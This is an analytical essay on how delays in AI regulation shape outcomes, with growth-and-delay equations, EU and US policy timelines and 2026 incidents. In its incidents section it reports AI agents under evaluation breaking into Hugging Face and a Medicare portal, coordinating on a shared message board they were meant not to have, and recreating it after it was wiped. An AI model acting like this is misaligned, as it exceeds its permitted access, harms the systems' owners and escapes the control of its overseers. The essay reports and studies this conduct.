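The team's main finding is that the path from an advance in AI to a rule has many steps, and the signal is weakened and delayed at each one. Experts may not raise the alarm because they think it is hopeless, or because the law does little to protect whistleblowers. Companies may make voluntary commitments with low standards and check their own compliance, which makes binding rules seem less necessary. They may also redefine "safety" to mean minor problems, which relieves political pressure without reducing the larger risk.

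Suppose the path has six steps, each of which takes two months and passes on 80 percent of the signal. After a year, only 26 percent is left. If one step tripled the signal instead of weakening it, 98 percent would get through, but it would still take a year. A strong step can make up for losses elsewhere because the steps' effects on the signal multiply, but delays add up, so a quick step cannot cancel the delay from a slow one.

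The team recommends both speeding up and amplifying the response to AI incidents. They think proposed transparency laws such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which may look too weak to matter, could be important if they help the government respond much faster to future incidents. But they consider it even more important to add gain, so that some steps in the response produce an output larger than their input. For example, the public might react strongly to an incident because they misunderstand it, want to punish someone, or reasonably conclude that worse is coming. Politicians might also go further than voters demand.

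Some of these kinds of amplification are more useful than others. A public that overreacts to last year's incident only raises the response strength, while one that considers what the incident implies about next year is also making a forecast, which can make up for some of the delay. Politicians who act before the pressure builds can compensate in the same way, provided they judge the trend correctly.

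### What the model leaves out

The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, the kind of test that showed that World3's pattern was fairly robust but its numbers were unreliable. They cite a lack of time and the limits of their software, and say that results requiring very precise settings would suggest an error in the model. Until someone does one, the team's suggestion that response speed and transparency are among the most powerful levers rests on the reasoning behind the diagram.

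The model also replaces individual incidents with a steady incident rate, similar to an expected value. The team acknowledges that this is artificial, because public anger often follows headline events that come at unpredictable times. If such events happen at random, once every two years on average, there is a 37 percent chance that two years will pass without one. Capability that doubles every year would quadruple in that time with no headline event to provoke a reaction, whereas in the smoothed version the reaction starts to build on the first day.

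Smoothing hides part of the delay in noticing a problem. It also spreads the effect of a large scandal over time, although in the weeks after one, politicians may pass a law that would have had no chance in a quiet year. A campaigner using the model could therefore underestimate how long they will wait for political action and how useful it would be to have a draft law ready when a scandal makes action possible.

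### Precise numbers for uncertain ideas

Critics of system dynamics object that putting numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. "Public grievance" has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how much regulation a given amount of it produces. A reader who sees grievance and regulation plotted on a graph may mistake the curves for a forecast.

WillPetillo and colleagues reply that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the model is for. They value the work of making causes and effects explicit and use the output mainly to check for consistency, whereas some modellers treat the output as the main product. They write, "Honest specificity generates uncertainty rather than suppressing it," and report that building the model made them less certain because unexamined assumptions became uncomfortable once they had to calculate with them.

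Their working method supports this reply. They began in the simulation tool, Insight Maker, where they kept building detailed parts that did not fit together. They made progress only after writing plain-English accounts of how they thought each feedback loop worked. Some members then checked these accounts against published research while others turned them into diagrams. When they could not turn part of a diagram into working equations, or the equations gave absurd results, they took this as a sign that they did not understand that part well enough.

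The reply is convincing about what the modellers learned, but less convincing about what other users would learn. The team designed the adjustable settings for activist organisations and policymakers, who can move a slider without having struggled over what it means. The documentation explains the reasons for each setting, but a user can easily skip it.

When a simulation produces an implausible result, the team reconsiders the logic behind it. This catches mistakes, but it also makes the model more likely to match what its builders already believed, so its agreement with their intuitions is weak evidence that those intuitions are right. Forrester's factory calculations were valuable partly because they contradicted what the managers expected.

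### A race between capability and its limiter

The team also built a much smaller model of a self-reinforcing process and something that limits it. The shape of the growth curve depends on two rates: how fast the growing quantity accelerates, and how fast the gap between it and the limiter turns into more limiter. If the second rate is lower, growth is exponential; if the rates are equal, it is linear; and if the second rate is higher, it levels off. The other settings affect only the timing and the final level.

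The team describes these results in words and graphs. One pair of equations that produces the same three outcomes is

x'(t) = a·[x(t) − L(t)]

L'(t) = b·[x(t) − L(t)]

Here x is capability and L is the limiter, such as the rules and safeguards that hold capability back. The gap between them, g = x − L, drives both. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

g'(t) = (a − b)·g(t)

If b is less than a, the gap grows exponentially and so does capability. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capability rises steadily. If b is greater than a, the gap shrinks to zero and capability levels off at

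x(0) + a·g(0)/(b − a)

By this last formula, if there is no limiter at the start and b is twice a, capability doubles before it stops growing. If b is only 10 percent greater than a, capability grows elevenfold, and if b is 10 percent less than a, it never stops growing. When a and b are close, a small error in either rate can change the outcome completely, which is another reason for a sensitivity analysis of the full model.

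### Adding a delay to the race

The limiter in these equations responds instantly, whereas the team's main finding about regulation is that it responds late. If the limiter grows in proportion to the gap a time τ earlier, the gap follows

g'(t) = a·g(t) − b·g(t−τ)

This is the weed-clearing equation, so aτ must be below 1 as well as b above a. Nishiguchi gives the exact limit on the delay when b is greater than a:

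τ < arccos(a/b)/√(b² − a²)

The table compares this limit with the level at which capability settles, assuming that there is no limiter at the start and that regulators respond only to the gap from then on. The delay then affects the path capability takes but not its final level, as long as the gap closes. A doubling time is the time capability takes to double without a limiter.

| Response strength b | Final capability, compared with the start | Delay must be below |
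|---|---|---|
| 1.1a | 11 times | 1.35 doubling times |
| 1.5a | 3 times | 1.09 |
| 2a | 2 times | 0.87 |
| 3a | 1.5 times | 0.63 |
| 5a | 1.25 times | 0.40 |
| 10a | 1.11 times | 0.21 |

A stronger response stops growth at a lower level but works only with a shorter delay. If capability doubles every year, a response with b = 2a works with a delay of up to 10 months, while one with b = 5a works only if the delay is under 5 months.

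This qualifies the team's advice to amplify the signal. Amplification is essential while b is below a, but it cannot help if the delay is longer than 1.44 doubling times and regulators respond only to the old gap. The team ranks amplification above speed. In this model, that ranking is right only if the delay is already fairly short.

Too much amplification causes swings. Suppose the delay is half a doubling time:

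| Response strength b | First peak in capability, compared with the start | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2.15 times | Settles at 2 times |
| 3a | 1.81 times | Settles at 1.5 times after shrinking swings |
| 5a | 1.63 times | Swings grow |

The strongest response has the lowest first peak, even though it is unstable. Someone who cares only about how high capability rises in the first few years might therefore accept the instability. But with b = 5a, the limiter keeps rising after the gap has closed, and capability then falls to about 0.7 times its starting level.

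A fall like that makes sense for AI systems in use, which a government can order companies to withdraw, but much less for the knowledge of how to build them. If capability could stop but not fall, the limiter would oscillate instead. Rules would become much stricter than necessary, then relax too far, and growth would resume from where it had stopped. This cycle could repeat many times.

### Delay inside AI's own growth

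AI development is also subject to delay, because a new model has to be trained, tested and put into use before it can help researchers build the next one. This delay slows growth, whereas a delay in regulation makes growth harder to control.

In the race above, growth acts immediately and the correction is delayed, whereas in AI's own loop the growth is delayed and the drag on progress acts immediately. Nishiguchi's theorem covers both cases. When growth is the delayed term, the delay affects only how fast the quantity grows or shrinks. Whether it grows or shrinks depends only on whether the delayed growth is stronger than the immediate drag.

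Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how much the speed changes. Suppose a research group makes a small unexpected advance, y. The advance makes future AI research more productive, but further progress also becomes harder because the group has already used up the easier ideas. In simplified notation, the advance follows

y'(t) = −s·y(t) + R·s·y(t−τ)

Here s is the rate at which growing difficulty erodes the advance, and it rises with the overall pace of research. R is the ratio of the progress that the advance generates through better AI to the progress lost to difficulty. Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. If R is above 1, small advances grow from one development cycle to the next.

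However fast research proceeds, the advance can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle, so the delay τ limits its growth rate to ln(R)/τ. With R = 1.5 and Burtsev's reference delay of half a year, the limit is 0.81 per year, which multiplies the advance by about 2.25 each year.

| Rate s, per year | Growth rate of the advance without delay | Growth rate with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
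| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |

Speeding up research a hundredfold would make the advance grow a hundred times faster if there were no delay, but with the delay the growth rate does not triple. Adding more computers and researchers therefore brings diminishing returns unless developers also shorten the cycle.

The cap still allows very fast change if R is large. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, in 0.45 years, which is less than one delay. Without AI feedback, the same step takes 72 years. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate different possibilities, and no direct measurements exist for the most important settings. But the scenario shows that regulators may have less than half a year to act even if a development cycle takes half a year.

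In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a more extreme kind of growth. In a common model of research automated by AI, output depends on two exponents. One measures how much additional research labour helps, and the other measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r, the first divided by the second, is above 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time, which economists usually take as a sign that the model has broken down.

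Li and colleagues prove that any fixed deployment delay D, however short, removes this explosion. A suitable power of capability, B, follows

B'(t) = C·B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from before the period began. Those values are finite, so B can grow only by a finite amount before the next period starts. The argument then repeats, and B never reaches infinity.

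Growth is still faster than exponential, because the logarithm of capability eventually grows by a factor of about r in every delay period D. With r = 1.386 and D = 3 months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability takes 6.4 months to grow from a thousand to a million times its original level, it reaches a trillion times that level after another 6.4 months.

The proof requires all feedback to be delayed. The result might not hold if some improvements helped researchers immediately, for instance through an update to a coding tool they already used. The value of r is also uncertain. Li and colleagues use it for illustration, and note that reports of how long companies run coding agents do not measure it.

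Even so, the result matters for a regulator whose own delay is fixed. Suppose capability now doubles once a year and its growth rate has started to double every 6.4 months. A regulator that takes six months to respond starts with aτ = 0.35, well inside the theoretical limit. Within ten months aτ passes 1, even though the regulator still responds in six months. If the developers' delay were six months instead of three, and everything else started the same, aτ would take nearly 20 months to pass 1.

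Requiring a period of testing before a company uses a new model in its own research would lengthen the developers' delay. The same period before public release would do less, because the company could already be using the model to build the next one. A mandatory wait also takes effect at the same point in every cycle, without anyone measuring a gap or waiting for an incident. The requirement would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders can see a public release much more easily than internal use.

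Slower growth does not ensure that safety research keeps up. Li and colleagues calculate that, without a delay, developers who move a fixed share of research effort from capability to other work, such as oversight, only postpone the explosion. To get ordinary exponential growth instead, they would have to raise the share to 47 percent when capability reaches ten times today's level and to 85 percent when it reaches a thousand times.

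Li and colleagues then give an example in which capability grows exponentially and the share of effort spent on oversight approaches 100 percent. Oversight still falls further and further behind, because here extra labour helps oversight research less than capability research, and oversight problems get harder faster. They therefore suggest measuring how well oversight research responds to extra labour and how quickly it gets harder, as well as how much money it receives. In the pausing model, better AI strengthens safety research, but that is not enough if it strengthens capability research more.

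## How late AI policy has been, and whether it has swung

The pausing model contains a long series of delays but gives no measurements for them. The dates of AI laws, executive orders and incidents since 2021 are enough to calculate some of these delays. They range from almost zero, when one company held back its own product, to more than six years for the main part of the European Union's AI Act.

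### Six and a half years in Europe

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Parliament and the national governments reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains why they did not. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by the European standards bodies. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems.

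In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules. Parliament agreed on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, had given final approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for standalone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Those for AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028.

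| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | April 2021 to December 2023 | 2.6 years |
| Deciding | December 2023 to July 2024 | 0.6 years |
| Taking effect | July 2024 to December 2027 | 3.4 years |

The 6.6-year delay leaves out the noticing stage, because no single event marks when that stage began. About half of the delay comes after the law was final. The Commission had asked for the standards seven months before the political agreement, so it tried to do some of the work in parallel.

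Lawmakers responded faster to the unexpected rise of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on these models, and Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. The chapter became law 19 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It began to apply 32 months after the release, and fines became possible after 44. Lawmakers could move this fast partly because they already had a bill to amend.

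A legislature can act promptly on one risk and still be late in addressing the one that turns out to matter. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

### A US order that lasted less than 15 months

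A US president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress. President Biden signed a broad one on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it.

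In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe as an attempt to override state AI laws in the name of national competitiveness. The orders avoided most of the delay involved in reaching agreement, but the next president could use the same shortcut.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues report in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, about two months later.

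Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the board, but the agents made a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The correction was quick enough but, like England's restrictions in the autumn of 2020, too weak.

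The investigators published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they studied. That is fast, since METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. On 21 September a scientific panel set up by the UN published a brief on the incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the intrusion, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit binds nobody until a court rules or the parties settle, and neither has happened as of December 2026, so the delay between the incident and a binding outcome continues.

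In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government therefore could not begin to respond for about three months, and improving its own procedures would not have helped. Requiring developers to report such breaches promptly would have removed most of that delay, provided the developer had noticed the breach.

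Anthropic, another AI developer, responded much faster to a danger in its own product. In April 2026 it decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

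| Case | Noticing | Agreeing and deciding | Taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | About 2 months, for OpenAI | About 4 months to California's lawsuit | Not yet |
| Medicare breach | About 3 months, for the government | Unfinished in November | Not yet |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Before release | Before release | At once |

Anthropic tested the model before release and needed nobody's agreement to restrict access to it. The restriction worked immediately, because people cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But it covered only one company's model and lasted only as long as the company wanted. Anthropic also does not notice every problem quickly. Nobody had been looking for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems until OpenAI disclosed its own incidents. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and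 found four such cases, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

### How far AI moves during a delay

Whether four months or six years is a long delay depends on how fast AI changes. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would slightly more than double in the four months between the Hugging Face intrusion and the lawsuit, and grow about 22-fold during the EU's 16-month postponement.

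The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace has not been constant. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but also a sixfold rise in the preceding nine months, or one doubling every 3.5 months.

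A time horizon does not measure danger. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover and covers only programming and AI research tasks. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

AI time horizons also seem to be shorter in ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*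 (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Even so, METR rates newer models just above its bar for designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

These objections suggest that the horizon overstates what AI can do, but it can also understate danger. An attacker may need an AI system to succeed only once, not nearly every time as an employer does. If a break-in works 5 percent of the time and 100 agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. Harm also depends on what the systems tend to do and how well people contain them, which the horizon doesn't measure.

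The delay equations need the doubling time of the problem itself, so the doubling time of the horizon can't be used in them directly. If danger rises with the square root of the time horizon, it doubles every 7.2 months, and the theoretical limit of 1.44 doubling times for a response to the old level is about 10 months. If danger rises with the square of the horizon, it doubles every 1.8 months and the limit is under 3 months. METR's figure is good evidence that a delay of several years is very long compared with the pace of the technology, but it doesn't establish whether four months is short enough.

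### Tightening and loosening since 2023

Policy has moved in both directions since the first large US order.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US order requires reports on the most powerful models | Tighter |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act | Tighter |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a safety bill for large models | No change |
| January 2025 | New US president revokes the 2023 order | Looser |
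| September 2025 | California's governor signs a narrower safety law | Tighter |
| December 2025 | US order seeks to override state AI laws | Looser |
| June 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk rules and bans "nudifier" tools | Both |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Tighter |

Taken together, these changes in AI policy look a little like a swing, with policy tightening until 2024, loosening in 2025, and tightening again by late 2026. But they come from governments that do not control one another's decisions, and the US government and California moved in opposite directions within three months. Even if a coin toss decided each year's overall direction, the direction would alternate over three years a quarter of the time.

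Only US federal policy has clearly reversed. The EU decided in 2026 to slow down, but the rules in force for companies there have only increased. Bans on some practices began to apply in February 2025, duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI in August 2026. A ban on tools that create fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the 2026 revision as delaying some requirements and expanding other restrictions. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

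A reversal can be an improvement rather than an overcorrection. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments should expect to revise AI rules as they learn what is needed. A government that replaces a useless rule with a better one may appear to swing when it is getting closer to its target.

### The regulatory sine curve

Financial regulation has a much longer history of tightening and loosening, and the leading explanation has little to do with delayed information. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, cohesive, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones, so banks usually prevail over investors. A crisis interrupts the banks' dominance because public anger makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians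 to organise everyone else and pass a reform. When the anger subsides, the banks regain their influence. Regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, uses the Dodd-Frank Act as his main example. Congress passed the act in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. Coffee dates the start of the retreat to 2012, when Congress eased rules for smaller companies. Regulators drafted elaborate limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the old level was probably too low and the new one may be too high, so he accepts that part of the retreat corrected mistakes.

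In the loop with only a delayed correction, a cycle near the edge of stability lasts about four delays. If late feedback caused the financial cycle, faster reform should be followed by a faster retreat, in roughly the same proportion. After the crash of 1929, Congress took about four years to pass its main reforms, which survived largely untouched for half a century. After 2008 it took about two years, and the retreat began two years later. The delay halved, but the time before the retreat shrank about 25-fold. These are only two cases, and the delay in noticing a reform's costs might have changed more than the delay in passing it. Still, Coffee's explanation fits better. He argues that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, that the reforms matched those villains more closely, and that few voters in 2010 understood rules about systemic risk.

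Some scholars doubt that there is a cycle at all. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that rules accumulate after crises because legislators rush through badly designed laws, which the US system of checks and balances then makes very hard to revise or repeal. Coffee and Romano are describing the same law, which shows how hard it is to agree on whether regulation has swung, even with a long record.

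### Four explanations for the changes in AI policy

Coffee's cycle begins with a disaster, but the AI rules of 2023 and 2024 followed a successful product launch and warnings about future harm, so his account fits the loosening better than the tightening. Coffee observes that nobody could have sought to repeal mutual fund regulation after Bernard Madoff's fraud, while the industry could easily lobby over technical definitions. This suggests that technical rules should go first. The EU's 2026 revision fits this expectation, since it postponed technical duties and added a ban on nudifier tools, a harm everyone could picture. But the official reason also explains the pattern, because the high-risk rules need technical standards that did not exist and the ban can work without them.

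Europe is also where Coffee expected the least retreat. In 2018 he argued that both reform and reaction are slow in the EU because no single party or election controls it. The postponement is possible evidence against this, especially as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind it. But according to Mills, only the dates of the duties for high-risk uses have changed, not their content. So far, that fits Coffee's account of Europe better than his account of the United States.

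A change of government is the simplest explanation for the January 2025 revocation, which came within hours of the new president taking office. It explains less in Europe, although a new Commission took office in December 2024. Coffee warns against relying too heavily on this explanation even in the United States, because Congress began to weaken financial rules well before Trump was elected.

The evidence for fading attention is mixed. AI was in the news almost constantly between 2023 and 2025, but interest may have moved away from its dangers. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and when the international meeting was held in Paris in February 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit. The incidents of 2026 brought attention back to the dangers, and California and Australia moved towards tighter control. Delayed feedback would also produce this sequence.

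Delayed feedback does not easily explain why AI policy loosened. A late regulator relaxes because its outdated information shows that the problem has shrunk, yet no measure of AI capability fell before January 2025. Governments might instead have been correcting for the burden of too much regulation. But the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they applied, so nobody could have measured their effects, and legislators were acting on what they expected to happen. A loop with one delay would also be equally late in both directions, but the EU took 39 months to get from a proposal to a published law and about 7 to get from a proposal to postpone part of it to final approval. However, changing a few dates is a much smaller task than writing a law.

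### What evidence would separate them

The explanations differ in what should set the timing of a swing.

| Explanation | When rules should loosen | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | A consistent time after the observed problem shrinks | Places with longer delays swing more slowly |
| Change of government | Soon after another party takes power | Swings follow elections, whatever the delay |
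| Lobbying | Gradually, once public pressure ends | Rules that cost organised firms most weaken first |
| Fading attention | As coverage and public concern fall | Rules tighten when attention returns, even without new harm |

US federal policy is a poor place to look for the first kind of evidence. The 2023 order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and a loop with that delay would have a cycle of about 3.7 years. Presidential elections come every four years, and real policy dates are too irregular for anyone to tell the two cycles apart. Even a rough estimate of the period would take three full cycles, which means waiting until late 2034.

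The EU's record is too short to show whether its policy oscillates. A delay of 6.6 years implies a cycle of about 26 years, and only about an eighth of that has passed since October 2023. Observing three cycles would take nearly 80 years, and the technology, the institutions and the delay itself would all have changed by then.

Comparing many places would be faster. US states with similar election calendars differ in how quickly they learn of incidents and pass laws, so researchers could check whether the slower states have longer swings. They could also study what happens when a government shortens its delay, such as by requiring developers to report incidents within days. The swings should then become quicker and smaller if late feedback drives them, but continue as before if elections do. Either comparison would have to record both when each rule was decided and when it took effect, because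 a rule decided earlier can otherwise look like a new reaction.

The delays are easier to measure than the swings they might cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. A laboratory could start without a law or its competitors' agreement. If building time fell while checking time stayed the same, outsiders would know that checking was falling behind, years before any policy cycle had run long enough to analyse.

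## A worked model of AI capability and a late regulator

AI policy is too new to show whether late responses make it oscillate, but a small model can show under what conditions they would. The model below is an illustration with round numbers, which matter less than how the results change when one assumption changes.

The model measures capability in doublings, so a rise of 1 means twice the capability and a rise of 3 means eight times. Capability grows by a = 3 doublings a year, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon. Safety capacity grows by s = 1 doubling a year, which is a guess, since nobody has measured it. The capability gap, g, is capability minus safety capacity, so it is zero when capability is exactly at the limit. A regulator halts growth whenever the gap was above zero τ = 1.5 years ago, and allows growth otherwise:

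g'(t) = a − s, if g(t−τ) ≤ 0

g'(t) = −s, if g(t−τ) > 0

A delay of 1.5 years is longer than California took to sue OpenAI and much shorter than the EU has spent on its high-risk rules. A halt stops capability from growing but does not reduce it, because developers cannot unlearn how to build their systems.

### The basic cycle

The gap widens by 2 doublings a year when growth is unrestricted and narrows by 1 doubling a year during a halt. The table starts when capability first reaches the limit, and both quantities are measured from that point.

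| Year | Event | Capability | Safety capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Capability reaches the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | The halt begins | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | Safety capacity catches up, but the halt continues | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | The halt ends | 4.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 6.75 | Capability reaches the limit again | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0 |

Capability keeps growing for one delay after it passes the limit, so the gap peaks at (a − s)τ = 3 doublings, where capability is eight times what society can safely handle. The halt also continues for one delay after the gap closes, so the gap falls to −sτ = −1.5 doublings, where capability is only about a third of what society can safely handle.

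A halt lasts aτ/s = 4.5 years, because the gap takes (a − s)τ/s to fall from its peak to zero and the regulator takes another τ to react. By the same reasoning, a period of growth lasts sτ/(a − s) + τ = aτ/(a − s) = 2.25 years.

The delay determines the size and length of the swings but doesn't affect the share of time that growth is halted, which is (a − s)/a, or two-thirds. Similarly, the time under restrictions in an epidemic hardly depended on the trigger. Capability grows by an average of 1 doubling a year, the same as safety capacity. Halving the delay would halve the peak and the trough without reducing capability growth in the long run.

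Engineers know this pattern from relay controllers, which can only switch fully on or off. In *Dynamics of symmetric dynamical systems with delayed switching* (2008), the control reverses one delay after the system crosses the switching line. According to *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019), adding a delay to such a switch can turn a steady balance into a repeating cycle. In the worked model, an on-off halt causes lasting swings even when the delay is short, although a short delay keeps them small. A bather adjusting a shower can avoid lasting swings by responding in proportion to the discomfort, if the response is gentle enough.

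### When safety capacity stands still or erodes

If safety capacity does not grow at all (s = 0), capability stops permanently at aτ = 4.5 doublings above the limit, about 23 times the safe level. The gap never closes, so the regulator never lifts the halt and there is no oscillation. The basic cycle depends on safety research and institutions catching up during each halt.

The cycle returns even when safety capacity grows slowly, but the halts are very long. If capacity grows by a quarter of a doubling a year, the gap peaks at 4.1 doublings and each halt lasts 18 years.

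Overshoot could also set off an erosion loop that damages safety capacity. Suppose each doubling of the gap takes ε doublings a year off the growth of safety capacity for as long as the gap is positive. During a halt, the gap then follows

g'(t) = −s + ε·g(t)

and it shrinks only if it is below s/ε. By the time the halt begins, it has reached (a − s)(e^(ετ) − 1)/ε. Comparing the two gives the longest delay at which a halt still works:

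τ < ln[a/(a − s)]/ε

With ε = 0.1, the limit on the delay is about 4 years. With the 1.5-year delay, ε can be at most 0.27. Beyond that, the gap keeps widening even though capability has stopped growing, and the model produces overshoot and collapse instead of a cycle. Nobody has estimated ε, so the useful result is that the delay has a limit.

### Slowing growth instead of stopping it

Even a measure as drastic as halving the growth of capability, from 3 doublings a year to 1.5, would not close the gap, because 1.5 is still above s. The gap would grow from 3 doublings when the slowdown begins to 8 doublings ten years later. Slowing growth to half a doubling a year would close the gap in 6 years, compared with 3 years for a full halt.

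A regulator could also respond in proportion to the old gap:

g'(t) = a − s − b·g(t−τ)

This is the shower equation with a constant push of a − s. The gap settles at (a − s)/b, where the response balances the push. As in Phillips's model of the economy, a response that depends only on the size of the gap never closes it completely.

| Response | bτ | Highest gap on the first rise | Standing gap | Capability at the standing gap |
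|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest without swings | 1/e | 8.2 doublings | 8.2 doublings | About 285 times the safe level |
| Stronger, with shrinking swings | 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 8 times |
| At the stability limit | π/2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |

These formulas apply only while capability growth stays above zero, because a regulator can at most stop growth. Growth reaches zero when the old gap is one and a half times the standing gap. In larger swings, the regulator therefore corrects less than the equation assumes, and a very strong proportional response behaves like the on-off halt.

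The first peak is at least 3 doublings for every response in the table, because nothing the regulator does takes effect for the first 1.5 years. The strength of the response can affect only what happens after that.

In this model, a gentle response can keep capability within the limit only if it starts much earlier than an abrupt halt. With the strongest response that causes no swings, the regulator must start slowing growth 8.2 doublings below the limit, about four years before capability would otherwise reach it. An abrupt halt can start as late as 3 doublings below the limit, or 1.5 years before.

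### How early the trigger must be

The basic cycle assumes that society survives every peak. Suppose instead that a gap of D doublings causes an irreversible catastrophe. The first overshoot is then fatal if D is below (a − s)τ. To prevent this, the regulator has to set the trigger at least (a − s)τ below D. If D is 2 doublings, the regulator must call the halt by the time the gap reaches −1, while capability is still half of what society can handle.

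The required distance grows quickly with the delay:

| Delay | Trigger must be below D by | How much capability grows relative to safety capacity in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.7 doublings | 1.6-fold |
| 1.5 years | 3 doublings | 8-fold |
| 6.6 years, as with the EU's high-risk rules | 13.2 doublings | About 9,400-fold |

A regulator with the longest delay would have to act while systems were still so weak that they would probably show no sign of the danger. Deciding in advance what capability level will trigger action shortens the delay, so that level can be set higher.

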